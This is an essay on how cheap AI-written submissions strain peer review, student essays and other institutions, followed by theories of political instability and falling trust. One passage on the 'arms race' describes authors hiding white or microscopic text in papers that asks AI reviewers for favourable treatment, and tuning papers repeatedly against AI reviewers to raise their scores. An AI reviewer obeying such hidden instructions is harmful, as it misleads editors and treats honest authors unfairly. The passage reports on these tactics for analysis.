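Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, studied 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews that the journal received between January 2021 and February 2026. They were the journal's AI task force, so they could use its internal records. They used Pangram, the detector that Shah and Levy used on legal complaints, to score each abstract for signs of AI writing.

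The journal received 42 percent more papers between January 2024 and November 2025 than in the 23 months before. ChatGPT was available for about half of the earlier period, so the figure may understate the change. Papers with little or no AI writing became less common, and papers with more of it made up the difference. This does not prove that AI led to more papers, since people who would have submitted anyway may have started writing with it.

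Gartenberg and colleagues found better evidence by comparing business schools. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by how much they published in a list of journals that includes *Organization Science*. Some schools then published much more in those journals, which suggests they rewarded these publications. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 such schools with 48 that had published as much before 2005 but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, the first group's submissions grew by about one extra paper per school per year, and all of that difference came from papers with signs of AI writing. The effect is small and the measure of incentives is indirect, but the result fits the idea that people use AI to write more when their careers depend on publication counts.

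Editors treated the heavily AI-written papers much less favourably:

| AI score of the abstract | Papers since ChatGPT | Desk rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The desk rejections partly protected reviewers. Papers scoring above 30 percent made up a quarter of submissions but only 18 percent of the papers editors sent for review.

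Abstracts also became harder to read, scoring on average 1.28 standard deviations lower on a standard scale of reading ease in January 2026 than in January 2021. That scale counts only the length of sentences and words, so it is a poor guide to the quality of the argument. By some other measures AI writing was better, with fewer passive verbs, less hedging and more specific detail. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, AI use no longer predicted rejection. AI may therefore harm a given paper less than the table suggests, and authors with weaker papers may rely on it more.

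More than 30 percent of the journal's recent reviews also show some AI writing. These reviews are harder to read than other reviews of the same paper, and they focus more on theory and less on data. They had no detectable effect on which papers editors rejected, perhaps because editors ignored them.

The journal coped by expanding from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 senior editors to about 60, which kept each senior editor's workload steady or reduced it. Some deputy editors still handle more than 250 papers a year. Nearly all the articles it has published since ChatGPT's release show little or no AI writing, so its standards seem to have held.

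One journal can't represent all of science, but others report similar pressure. Springer Nature's submissions grew by more than 30 percent to 3.1 million in 2025, according to *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026). Resubmissions may account for part of such growth, since authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) reports that between 2022 and 2025 desk rejections grew by 72 percent while all editorial decisions grew by 43 percent. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), an account of an editors' panel, one editor says he has to invite about five people to get two reviews. The panel linked the growth to AI but could not establish that AI had caused it.

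### What an acceptance is worth

Hiring and promotion committees often treat acceptance as evidence that a paper is good. In a sample of 18,787 ICLR submissions, Knight estimated that acceptance had become a weaker predictor of how often other researchers later cited a paper. According to Wang and colleagues, Knight suggests this happened because reviewers have less attention for each paper and polished writing no longer helps them decide which papers deserve it. But citations are a rough measure of quality, and acceptance can itself increase them by making a paper more visible.

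Arbuzov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the scores that ICLR reviewers gave before they read authors' replies. They estimated how strongly two reviews of the same paper agreed, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical. They then simulated each year's conference to see how often it would reject a paper in the top tenth:

| ICLR meeting | Papers reviewed | Agreement between reviews | Top-tenth papers rejected (simulated) |
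|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 13% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 25% |

These simulations define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers would agree on, so they cannot count good papers that everyone underrated. They also leave out the discussion that follows the first scores. Agreement among reviewers' final scores showed no clear trend from 2018 to 2025.

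Careless reviewing does not seem to explain the decline, at least up to 2025. Reviewers' scores for the same paper were no further apart than in 2023. But clear accepts fell from 12 percent of scores to 7.8 percent, and more papers clustered around the borderline, where a small difference of opinion decides the outcome. Either the new papers were mostly middling or reviewers had become reluctant to give high marks.

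Arbuzov and colleagues attribute most of the sharp drop in 2027 to two changes in reviewing, and little of it to further disagreement among reviewers. By November, papers had about three reviews each, down from nearly four, and reviewers chose from four possible scores instead of six. Bringing back the fourth review would add about fifty years of work and recover less than half of the loss.

Reviews have also started to repeat one another. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) finds that the overlap in criticisms between reviews of the same ICLR paper rose from 12.2 percent in 2026 to 22.0 percent in 2027. Agreement on scores did not improve, so three reviews may now give an editor less independent information than before.

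### New rules since 2025

The first widely noticed rule came from arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers before peer review. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles, which summarise other people's research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion, unless they had already passed peer review. Ma reports that AI had made papers without new results quick and easy to write. The rule reduced the archive's work by passing the checking to journals and conferences that were themselves short of reviewers.

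In 2026 arXiv also limited each submitter to two papers a month, according to Naito. Few people write 24 papers a year, so the limit mainly affects people who produce papers in bulk. Co-authors can still get around it by taking turns to submit.

The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) tried adding reviewing capacity instead. It received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 committee members. In the autumn of 2025 it gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review, in addition to at least two human reviews. The AI system examined each paper in five stages, running code to test calculations and searching the web for related work, and then criticised and revised its own draft. All the AI reviews were ready within a day, and each cost less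 than a dollar. They gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewers.

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine questions, with the largest gap, 0.67 points, for finding technical errors. They rated AI reviews worse on the other three, for dwelling on minor issues, making more technical errors and offering slightly more unhelpful suggestions. About 54 percent of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20 percent did not.

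The survey has weaknesses, since only a small share of participants answered and Biswas and colleagues had built the system they were evaluating. Nearly half of the committee members who responded said that the AI review missed something a person would probably have caught, and only 14 percent said it had changed their view of the paper. The trial showed that AI can supply a useful extra opinion very cheaply. It could not show whether AI saves reviewers time, because they still wrote all their own reviews and had one more to read.

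ICLR limited each author to twenty papers for its 2027 meeting, and each could submit only one without providing an eligible reviewer. It also limited submissions by "new authors", people who had never published at a major AI conference. The number of papers it reviewed still more than doubled. The limit on new authors is also hard on talented newcomers, who have no record to show and may have the most to gain from an impartial reading.

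The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, went further with experimental rules for 2027. Its program committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors can submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and named, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. In November 2026 the public list had 1,665 submissions, about double the roughly 800 at recent meetings.

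The video is a clever way to screen submissions, because it takes little effort from someone who understands the proof and a lot from someone who does not. Public names make people more careful about what they submit, though reviewers may then favour famous authors. The rules do not assume that AI-assisted papers are wrong, and the extra submissions may include many good results. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) similarly distinguishes papers about research that nobody did from papers by AI systems that really ran the experiments. Checks for fraud can catch the first kind, but reviewers have to judge whether the results of the second kind matter.

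### The arms race between authors and reviewers

Wang and colleagues expect authors and reviewers to keep adapting to each other. As papers become easier to write, reviewers receive more of them and turn to AI for help. Authors learn what AI reviewers rate highly, organisers add defences, and authors look for ways around them. These papers and reviews may then become training material for later AI systems.

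Automated reviewing is open to manipulation because authors can practise on it. A human reviewer gives one opinion months later, but an author can run a paper through an AI reviewer a hundred times and keep every change that raises the score. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers rewrote papers this way without changing the evidence, and scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. Some authors have also hidden instructions in their papers. An audit in July 2025 found 18 papers on arXiv with text, often white or microscopic, asking AI reviewers for favourable treatment.

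For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Machine Learning hid marks in papers to catch reviewers who had promised not to use AI but did so anyway. Staff checked the suspicious reviews by hand and penalised reviewers who had broken the promise.

Several links in this account lack proof:

- **AI and the number of papers.** One large study found that researchers who seemed to adopt AI posted 36 to 60 percent more papers, depending on the archive. Critics showed that its method would find a similar increase even if AI had no effect, because people who are already writing more are more likely to be classified as adopters.
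- **Manipulation and real decisions.** The experiments changed the scores of AI reviewers, but there is little evidence that manipulation has changed which papers a conference accepted.
- **Evasion after a new rule.** Researchers have shown many ways to fool detectors, but nobody has followed authors at a real conference from a new defence to their response and the organisers' next move.
- **Damage to later AI systems.** AI developers do train systems on papers and reviews, but nobody has traced a particular bad paper through such a system to a later bad decision.

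*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) models the same contest as a game. It also cautions that ICLR's counts of submissions and reviews do not show that automation caused the growth, or that any particular reviewer had more work.

The account also depends on how good AI reviewers become. When researchers broke the reasoning in published papers, the AI reviewers they tested scored those versions about the same as versions with harmless edits. A reviewer that reliably noticed broken reasoning would be much harder to fool with better wording. Newer systems may already be better at this, and authors could use them to find and fix real mistakes before submitting, which would be a good outcome.

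### Essays and exams

University teachers face a related problem with student essays. In a 2025 survey of 1,041 British undergraduates by the Higher Education Policy Institute, 88 percent had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. Universities decide how many students to admit and how many essays to set, so easier writing doesn't increase their marking load the way it increases submissions to journals. But a good essay is no longer reliable evidence that the student understands the subject.

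Many teachers have responded by going back to handwritten exams. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that sales of blue books, the booklets American students write exams in, had risen over two academic years by more than 30 percent at Texas A&M University and by 80 percent at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025, the University of Sydney adopted both supervised assessments, where it can control the use of AI, and open ones, where students may use it.

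Supervised exams quickly restore screening, but they test only what a student can do in two or three hours, while a long essay also teaches research and revision. We can't tell from blue-book sales whether students now learn more or less.

### Failure or fast adaptation?

These institutions moved quickly compared with earlier cases. The first learned journals appeared about two centuries after Gutenberg. The AAAI trial and the arXiv rule on review articles both came less than three years after ChatGPT, and the monthly limit and the new ICLR and STOC rules followed within about a year. A small committee can change a conference's rules for its next meeting, whereas a federal court needs Congress to add judges.

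Rules adopted quickly may not work well. Submission limits cap how many papers each person can send but do little when the number of authors is growing, and ICLR's scoring changes seem to have made its decisions worse. Most of the new measures are too recent for anyone to know whether they improved the quality of accepted papers. AAAI's results, the most detailed so far, cover opinions of the reviews rather than the quality of its decisions.

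The exposure prediction only partly fits peer review. Anyone can submit a paper and expert time is limited, but an editor can reject a paper in minutes, which a judge cannot do with a lawsuit. This is probably why *Organization Science* kept up its standards while ICLR, which sends most of its papers to several reviewers, had more trouble. But a hurried editor may reject an unusual paper that deserved a careful reading.

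Universities could ease the pressure on peer review by reading only a few of each candidate's papers closely when they hire and promote people, which would remove the reward for writing many. Jiang simulated 30,000 business school researchers sending papers to 100 journals and found that a surge of AI-written papers hurt junior staff most, because committees may judge them by the publication records of colleagues who faced less competition. The model's parameters are assumptions, so its exact results mean little.

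None of this has led to unrest, but bad research can do harm outside universities, and did so before generative AI. In 2020, a paper based on data that nobody could verify led the World Health Organization to pause part of a major trial of COVID-19 treatments, according to Naito.

The more immediate risk is that volunteer reviewers will stop reviewing. One respondent to a survey of software engineering researchers, *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), planned to refuse any review in 2026 unless the topic was fascinating, and expected others to do the same. *The Verification Bottleneck* uses a theoretical model to show how such withdrawals can worsen the loss from easily produced papers. The journal *Organization Science* has already doubled its number of senior editors once. If submissions rose another 42 percent, it would need about 25 more to keep each editor's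 workload the same.

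## Other explanations of the same instability

Demonstrations and riots became much more common in several rich democracies after 2010, and trust in many parliaments had been falling since the 1990s. The mismatch theory is one possible explanation, but easily produced submissions have strained courts, agencies and journals without causing unrest, so something else may be responsible. Other researchers blame slow-building social pressures, economic crises, or institutions that do their jobs badly. A newer argument is that AI harms institutions mainly when they use it themselves.

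### Wages, elites and public debt

Structural-demographic theory compares revolutions with earthquakes. Pressure builds up over decades, and then a trigger that nobody could have predicted releases it. The American sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed the theory in 1991, and Peter Turchin, a former ecologist, developed it into a tool for forecasting. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, multiply three pressures together:

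political stress = popular distress × competition among elites × weakness of the state

Popular distress rises when wages fall relative to GDP per person, and when more people live in cities or are in their twenties. Competition among elites rises when their numbers grow faster than the supply of government posts, or when each member's income falls relative to GDP per person. State weakness is measured as government debt relative to GDP, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the state. Because the model multiplies these pressures, a 25 percent rise in each of the three nearly doubles the total.

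Low wages contribute to instability by enlarging the elite as well as by impoverishing workers. Suppose half the population works and the average wage equals GDP per person, so workers receive half of all income and the elite receives the rest. If the wage falls to 80 percent of GDP per person, the elite's share grows from 50 to 60 percent, and more people can join it. But if the elite then doubles in size, its average member gets 40 percent less than before wages fell. Turchin and Korotayev consider the resulting competition within the elite the most important cause of instability, ahead of poverty.

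In a letter to *Nature* in 2010, Turchin forecast "growing instability" in western Europe and the United States over the following ten years. This went against the trend, since violent unrest in the main Western countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years.

Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against a database of riots and anti-government demonstrations of at least about 100 people. In the United States both became roughly ten times as frequent after 2010, and unrest also rose sharply in Britain, France, Italy and Spain. Peaceful demonstrations outnumbered riots by five to one in the United States, whereas riots had dominated the unrest of the late 1960s.

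The forecast got the direction right when many people expected continued calm, and few social theories have done as well. But Turchin was assessing his own prediction, and "growing instability" is a vague prediction when instability starts unusually low. He published the details of the American model only in 2013, though he has since shared the data and code (Turchin, 2020). The database also relies partly on newspaper archives, and reporters may find protests more easily now that participants post videos of them.

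A further difficulty is that unrest rose in all five countries at about the same time. Pressures that build up separately in each country should reach a dangerous level at different times. A shared cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the smartphone, would explain the timing more simply. Turchin and Korotayev had full models only for the United States and Britain, so they could not show that stress was also rising in the other three.

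The theory covers a longer span of history than the mismatch theory, which is an advantage. Turchin (2012), in *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010*, counted 1,590 riots, lynchings, terrorist attacks and similar events. American violence peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, long before the web. He infers a cycle of about 50 years, but three peaks are weak evidence for a cycle, and the peak expected around 1820 did not occur. Researchers have also applied the theory to more than twenty historical crises, including the fall of the Roman Republic. Most of these are societies that broke down, and a fair test also needs societies that stayed calm under similar pressure.

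In a country where mobile internet spreads quickly while wages keep pace with the economy and good jobs are plentiful, the mismatch theory predicts instability and structural-demographic theory predicts calm. Forecasts for more countries would let researchers make this comparison. *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan* (Orlandi and Turchin, 2025) extends the structural-demographic method to a country whose politics have been much quieter than America's, and covers the years up to 2050.

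### Economic shocks

A simpler explanation is that people who lose jobs or savings blame whoever is in power. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch tested this in *Going to Extremes* (2016), using more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30 percent, for example from 10 percent of voters to 13. Governments lost seats, parliaments split into more parties, and protests and riots became more common. This pattern did not follow recessions without a financial crisis, even deep ones. People may blame elites for a banking collapse and resent bank bailouts, but excuse a recession that follows an oil shock.

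*The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism* (2017), by Yann Algan, Sergei Guriev and two co-authors, compares European regions before and after the 2008 crisis. Where unemployment rose more, trust in national and European political institutions fell more and populist parties gained more votes. Trust in other people hardly changed, so unemployment did not just make people more negative in general.

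Unemployment and distrust could also rise together because badly governed regions have both. Algan and colleagues therefore looked only at job losses that came from a region's reliance on construction before the crisis, since the building boom collapsed everywhere, however well local politicians had behaved. Distrust still rose with these job losses.

The 3G study, which Guriev also worked on, found that a decade of mobile internet lowered approval of government about as much as a 2.2-point rise in unemployment. Greek unemployment rose by almost 20 points between 2008 and 2013. If the effect of unemployment grows in proportion, that rise lowered approval about nine times as much as 3G did in an average region. The comparison is rough, because few regions in the study had a slump as severe as Greece's, but it suggests that the economic crisis mattered far more than mobile internet in the worst-hit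 countries.

The explanations predict different outcomes when jobs return. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch found that the political effects of a crisis mostly fade within ten years. If cheap information is the cause, instability should continue after the economy recovers, because people keep their phones. The American record favours a lasting cause. By 2018 unemployment was below 4 percent, lower than before the crisis, yet protests were still trending upward. That cause may not be information, though, since wages had also lagged behind the economy for decades, as Turchin's model would require.

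### Institutions that fail people

People may also distrust an institution because it treats them badly or fails to do its job. If so, trust should vary between institutions according to how well each one performs.

The best long-run evidence comes from a study that the political scientist Viktor Valgarðsson and his colleagues published in 2025. As Valgarðsson (2026) summarises it, they combined 50 survey projects covering 143 countries and six institutions. For the 89 countries that were mostly democratic, a simple straight-line estimate gives these changes between 1990 and 2019:

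| Institution | Change in the share of people who trust it |
|---|---|
| Parliament | −8 points |
| Government | −7 points |
| Legal system | no clear trend |
| Civil service | +5 points |
| Police | +12 points |

Another method gives a fall of 18 points for parliaments, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but every method shows one. The trend also varies by country. Trust in parliament fell in about 36 democracies, and most of the others had no clear trend, but it rose in Denmark, Ecuador, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. According to The News Minute's *Trust in politics is in long-term decline around the world*, trust in the legal system has fallen in many countries in eastern Europe and Latin America, and more recently in the United States.

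The overload version of the mismatch theory predicts almost the opposite of what this table shows. If a flood of submissions were destroying public trust, the police and the civil service, which have to respond to the public, should have lost trust before parliaments, which can ignore most of their mail. But the surveys stop in 2019, so they cannot show how AI-written claims and complaints have affected trust.

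Loss of gatekeeping fits better. People know the police and the benefits office partly from their own dealings with them, but they know parliament almost entirely through the media, so a change in the media should affect trust in parliament more. But the timing fits poorly. Trust in political parties fell most steeply in the 1990s, when few people were online, and trust in parliaments and governments dropped sharply after the 2008 crisis. Loss of gatekeeping also doesn't explain why trust in the police rose while phone videos of police violence were spreading around the world.

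Falling crime in many rich countries since the 1990s could explain the rise, which would support the performance view. But that view becomes circular if researchers treat distrust of a parliament as evidence that it performed badly. They therefore need a separate measure of performance, such as corruption, unemployment or the time taken to pay a benefit.

A good test of the two explanations would be a country whose government becomes more honest and efficient by such measures while its citizens gain unfiltered access to every scandal. Approval should rise if trust depends on performance and fall if it depends on gatekeepers. The 3G study came close to this test, and its results favoured performance, since approval rose in the least corrupt countries.

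The proposed remedies differ too. Valgarðsson, in *Can political trust be rebuilt?*, recommends making societies more equal and giving citizens more ways to influence decisions, such as assemblies chosen by lot. Neither would help a parliament handle information faster, and an assembly would probably slow it down.

Distrust may also be less dangerous than it sounds. Valgarðsson notes that distrustful people, when asked, do not seem to support autocracy more than others do. They may still vote for politicians who would weaken democracy, because they like an outsider's promises or think the other parties are no more democratic.

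### When institutions use AI themselves

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions". They think an institution harms itself when it hands work to AI, even if the system performs as designed, and this worries them more than what arrives from outside.

One danger Hartzog and Silbey see is the loss of expertise. A clerk who lets software summarise every file gets less practice at reading them and no longer passes that skill on to a successor. Another is that software hides choices that people should make openly. If a program rejects a medical claim, the patient may never learn which rule it applied, and no official has to defend or reconsider the rule. Software also removes people who might object. They give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning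 of American missiles was a false alarm and did not report an attack.

Their last concern is isolation, because institutions depend on colleagues who argue with and trust one another. In a survey they cite, 42 percent of people who had received sloppy AI-generated work from a colleague saw that colleague as less trustworthy.

The Dutch benefits scandal is one of the stronger examples offered for institutional mismatch. Tax officials used an automated system to look for fraud and wrongly accused about 30,000 parents, many of whom had to repay large sums. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. But harsh laws and officials who ignored complaints caused much of the harm, and the system was far simpler than a modern chatbot. The Netherlands then held an ordinary election, which the prime minister's party won.

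Most of Hartzog and Silbey's other evidence comes from recent incidents and early studies of individual workers, which make the mechanisms plausible but don't show that any institution is dying. Their remarks on how rarely AI produces original ideas already look dated. They also borrow from the mismatch theory when they write about the press, blaming a glut of cheap content for using up the public's attention, much as Simon did.

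Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that they never say what they are comparing AI with. In his abstract, published in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that they seem to be comparing it with ideal courts, universities and newspapers. Real ones are often slow, expensive or biased, and AI might reduce some of those faults. For a tenant who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to a chatbot's flawed advice is usually no advice. Perlman wants people to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each use of AI separately.

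Perlman has a point, and the mismatch theory also needs to show that institutions once worked well. He may not be neutral, though. The law professor Paul Horwitz, reviewing both papers for Jotwell, writes that Suffolk has embraced AI enthusiastically, and Perlman disclosed that the AI model Claude helped draft his reply.

The disagreement depends partly on whether the damage could be undone. Horwitz reads Hartzog and Silbey as asking for precaution because the harm may be catastrophic and permanent. Perlman's approach of trying and adjusting would be sensible if a court could restore its clerks' skills within a year of dropping a bad tool, but waiting for proof of harm would be much riskier if the court first had to train a new generation of clerks. Hartzog and Silbey offer little evidence on how long such skills take to rebuild.

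Hartzog and Silbey's argument conflicts with the mismatch theory most clearly over how to repair overwhelmed institutions. If two courts receive the same flood of AI-drafted lawsuits and only one uses AI to read and sort them, the mismatch theory predicts that this court will do better, because it has added capacity. Hartzog and Silbey's argument implies that its judgments and reputation will get worse over the years, even if its backlog shrinks. Governments have adopted AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases of flooding that Schmitz and colleagues collected, so researchers could start making this comparison now.

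### Mismatch as an amplifier

These explanations can all be partly true. Horwitz suggests that AI may be speeding up a decline in trust in institutions and respect for their rules that began before it arrived. Mismatch could work in the same way, with unemployment, low wages or corruption causing the grievance and cheap information spreading it further or slowing institutions' response. The African phone study fits this pattern, since coverage increased protest only when the economy was doing badly.

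Turchin's formula can already account for such an effect, because distrust of government is one of its inputs. In the 3G study, confidence in government fell by 2.5 points from 51 percent. If distrust therefore rose from 49 to 51.5 percent and nothing else changed, political stress would rise by about 5 percent. American federal debt grew from roughly 63 percent of GDP in 2007 to about 100 percent in 2012, which on its own would raise political stress by nearly 60 percent. If the formula's unproven assumptions about debt and distrust are right, mobile internet is a minor contributor.

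Information may matter more as a trigger of unrest than as a source of the underlying pressure. Turchin and Korotayev treat the killing of George Floyd by Minneapolis police in May 2020 as the event that released pressure built up over decades. A teenager's phone video spread news of the killing around the world within a day or so. Phones may therefore increase the number of local injustices that can set off national unrest.

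The amplifier version is more plausible than the strong theory but harder to disprove. If unrest follows a new information technology, its defenders can say that information amplified a grievance, and if no unrest follows, they can say that there was too little grievance to amplify. To test it, researchers would have to measure the grievance before the technology arrives and state in advance how much more unrest they expect where both are present.

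They would also have to show that a weak institution was part of the process, as Huntington's account requires, because phones can help angry people find one another even where courts and ministries work well.

A good test would compare regions with similar job losses and phone coverage, but whose benefits offices differ in how well they cope with a surge of AI-written claims. Some offices would have spare staff and keep paying on time, while others would fall months behind. If unrest rose more where payments were late, the backlog would have contributed to it beyond the effects of unemployment and phones. If unrest rose equally in both groups of regions, the mismatch would still exist, but it would not explain the unrest.
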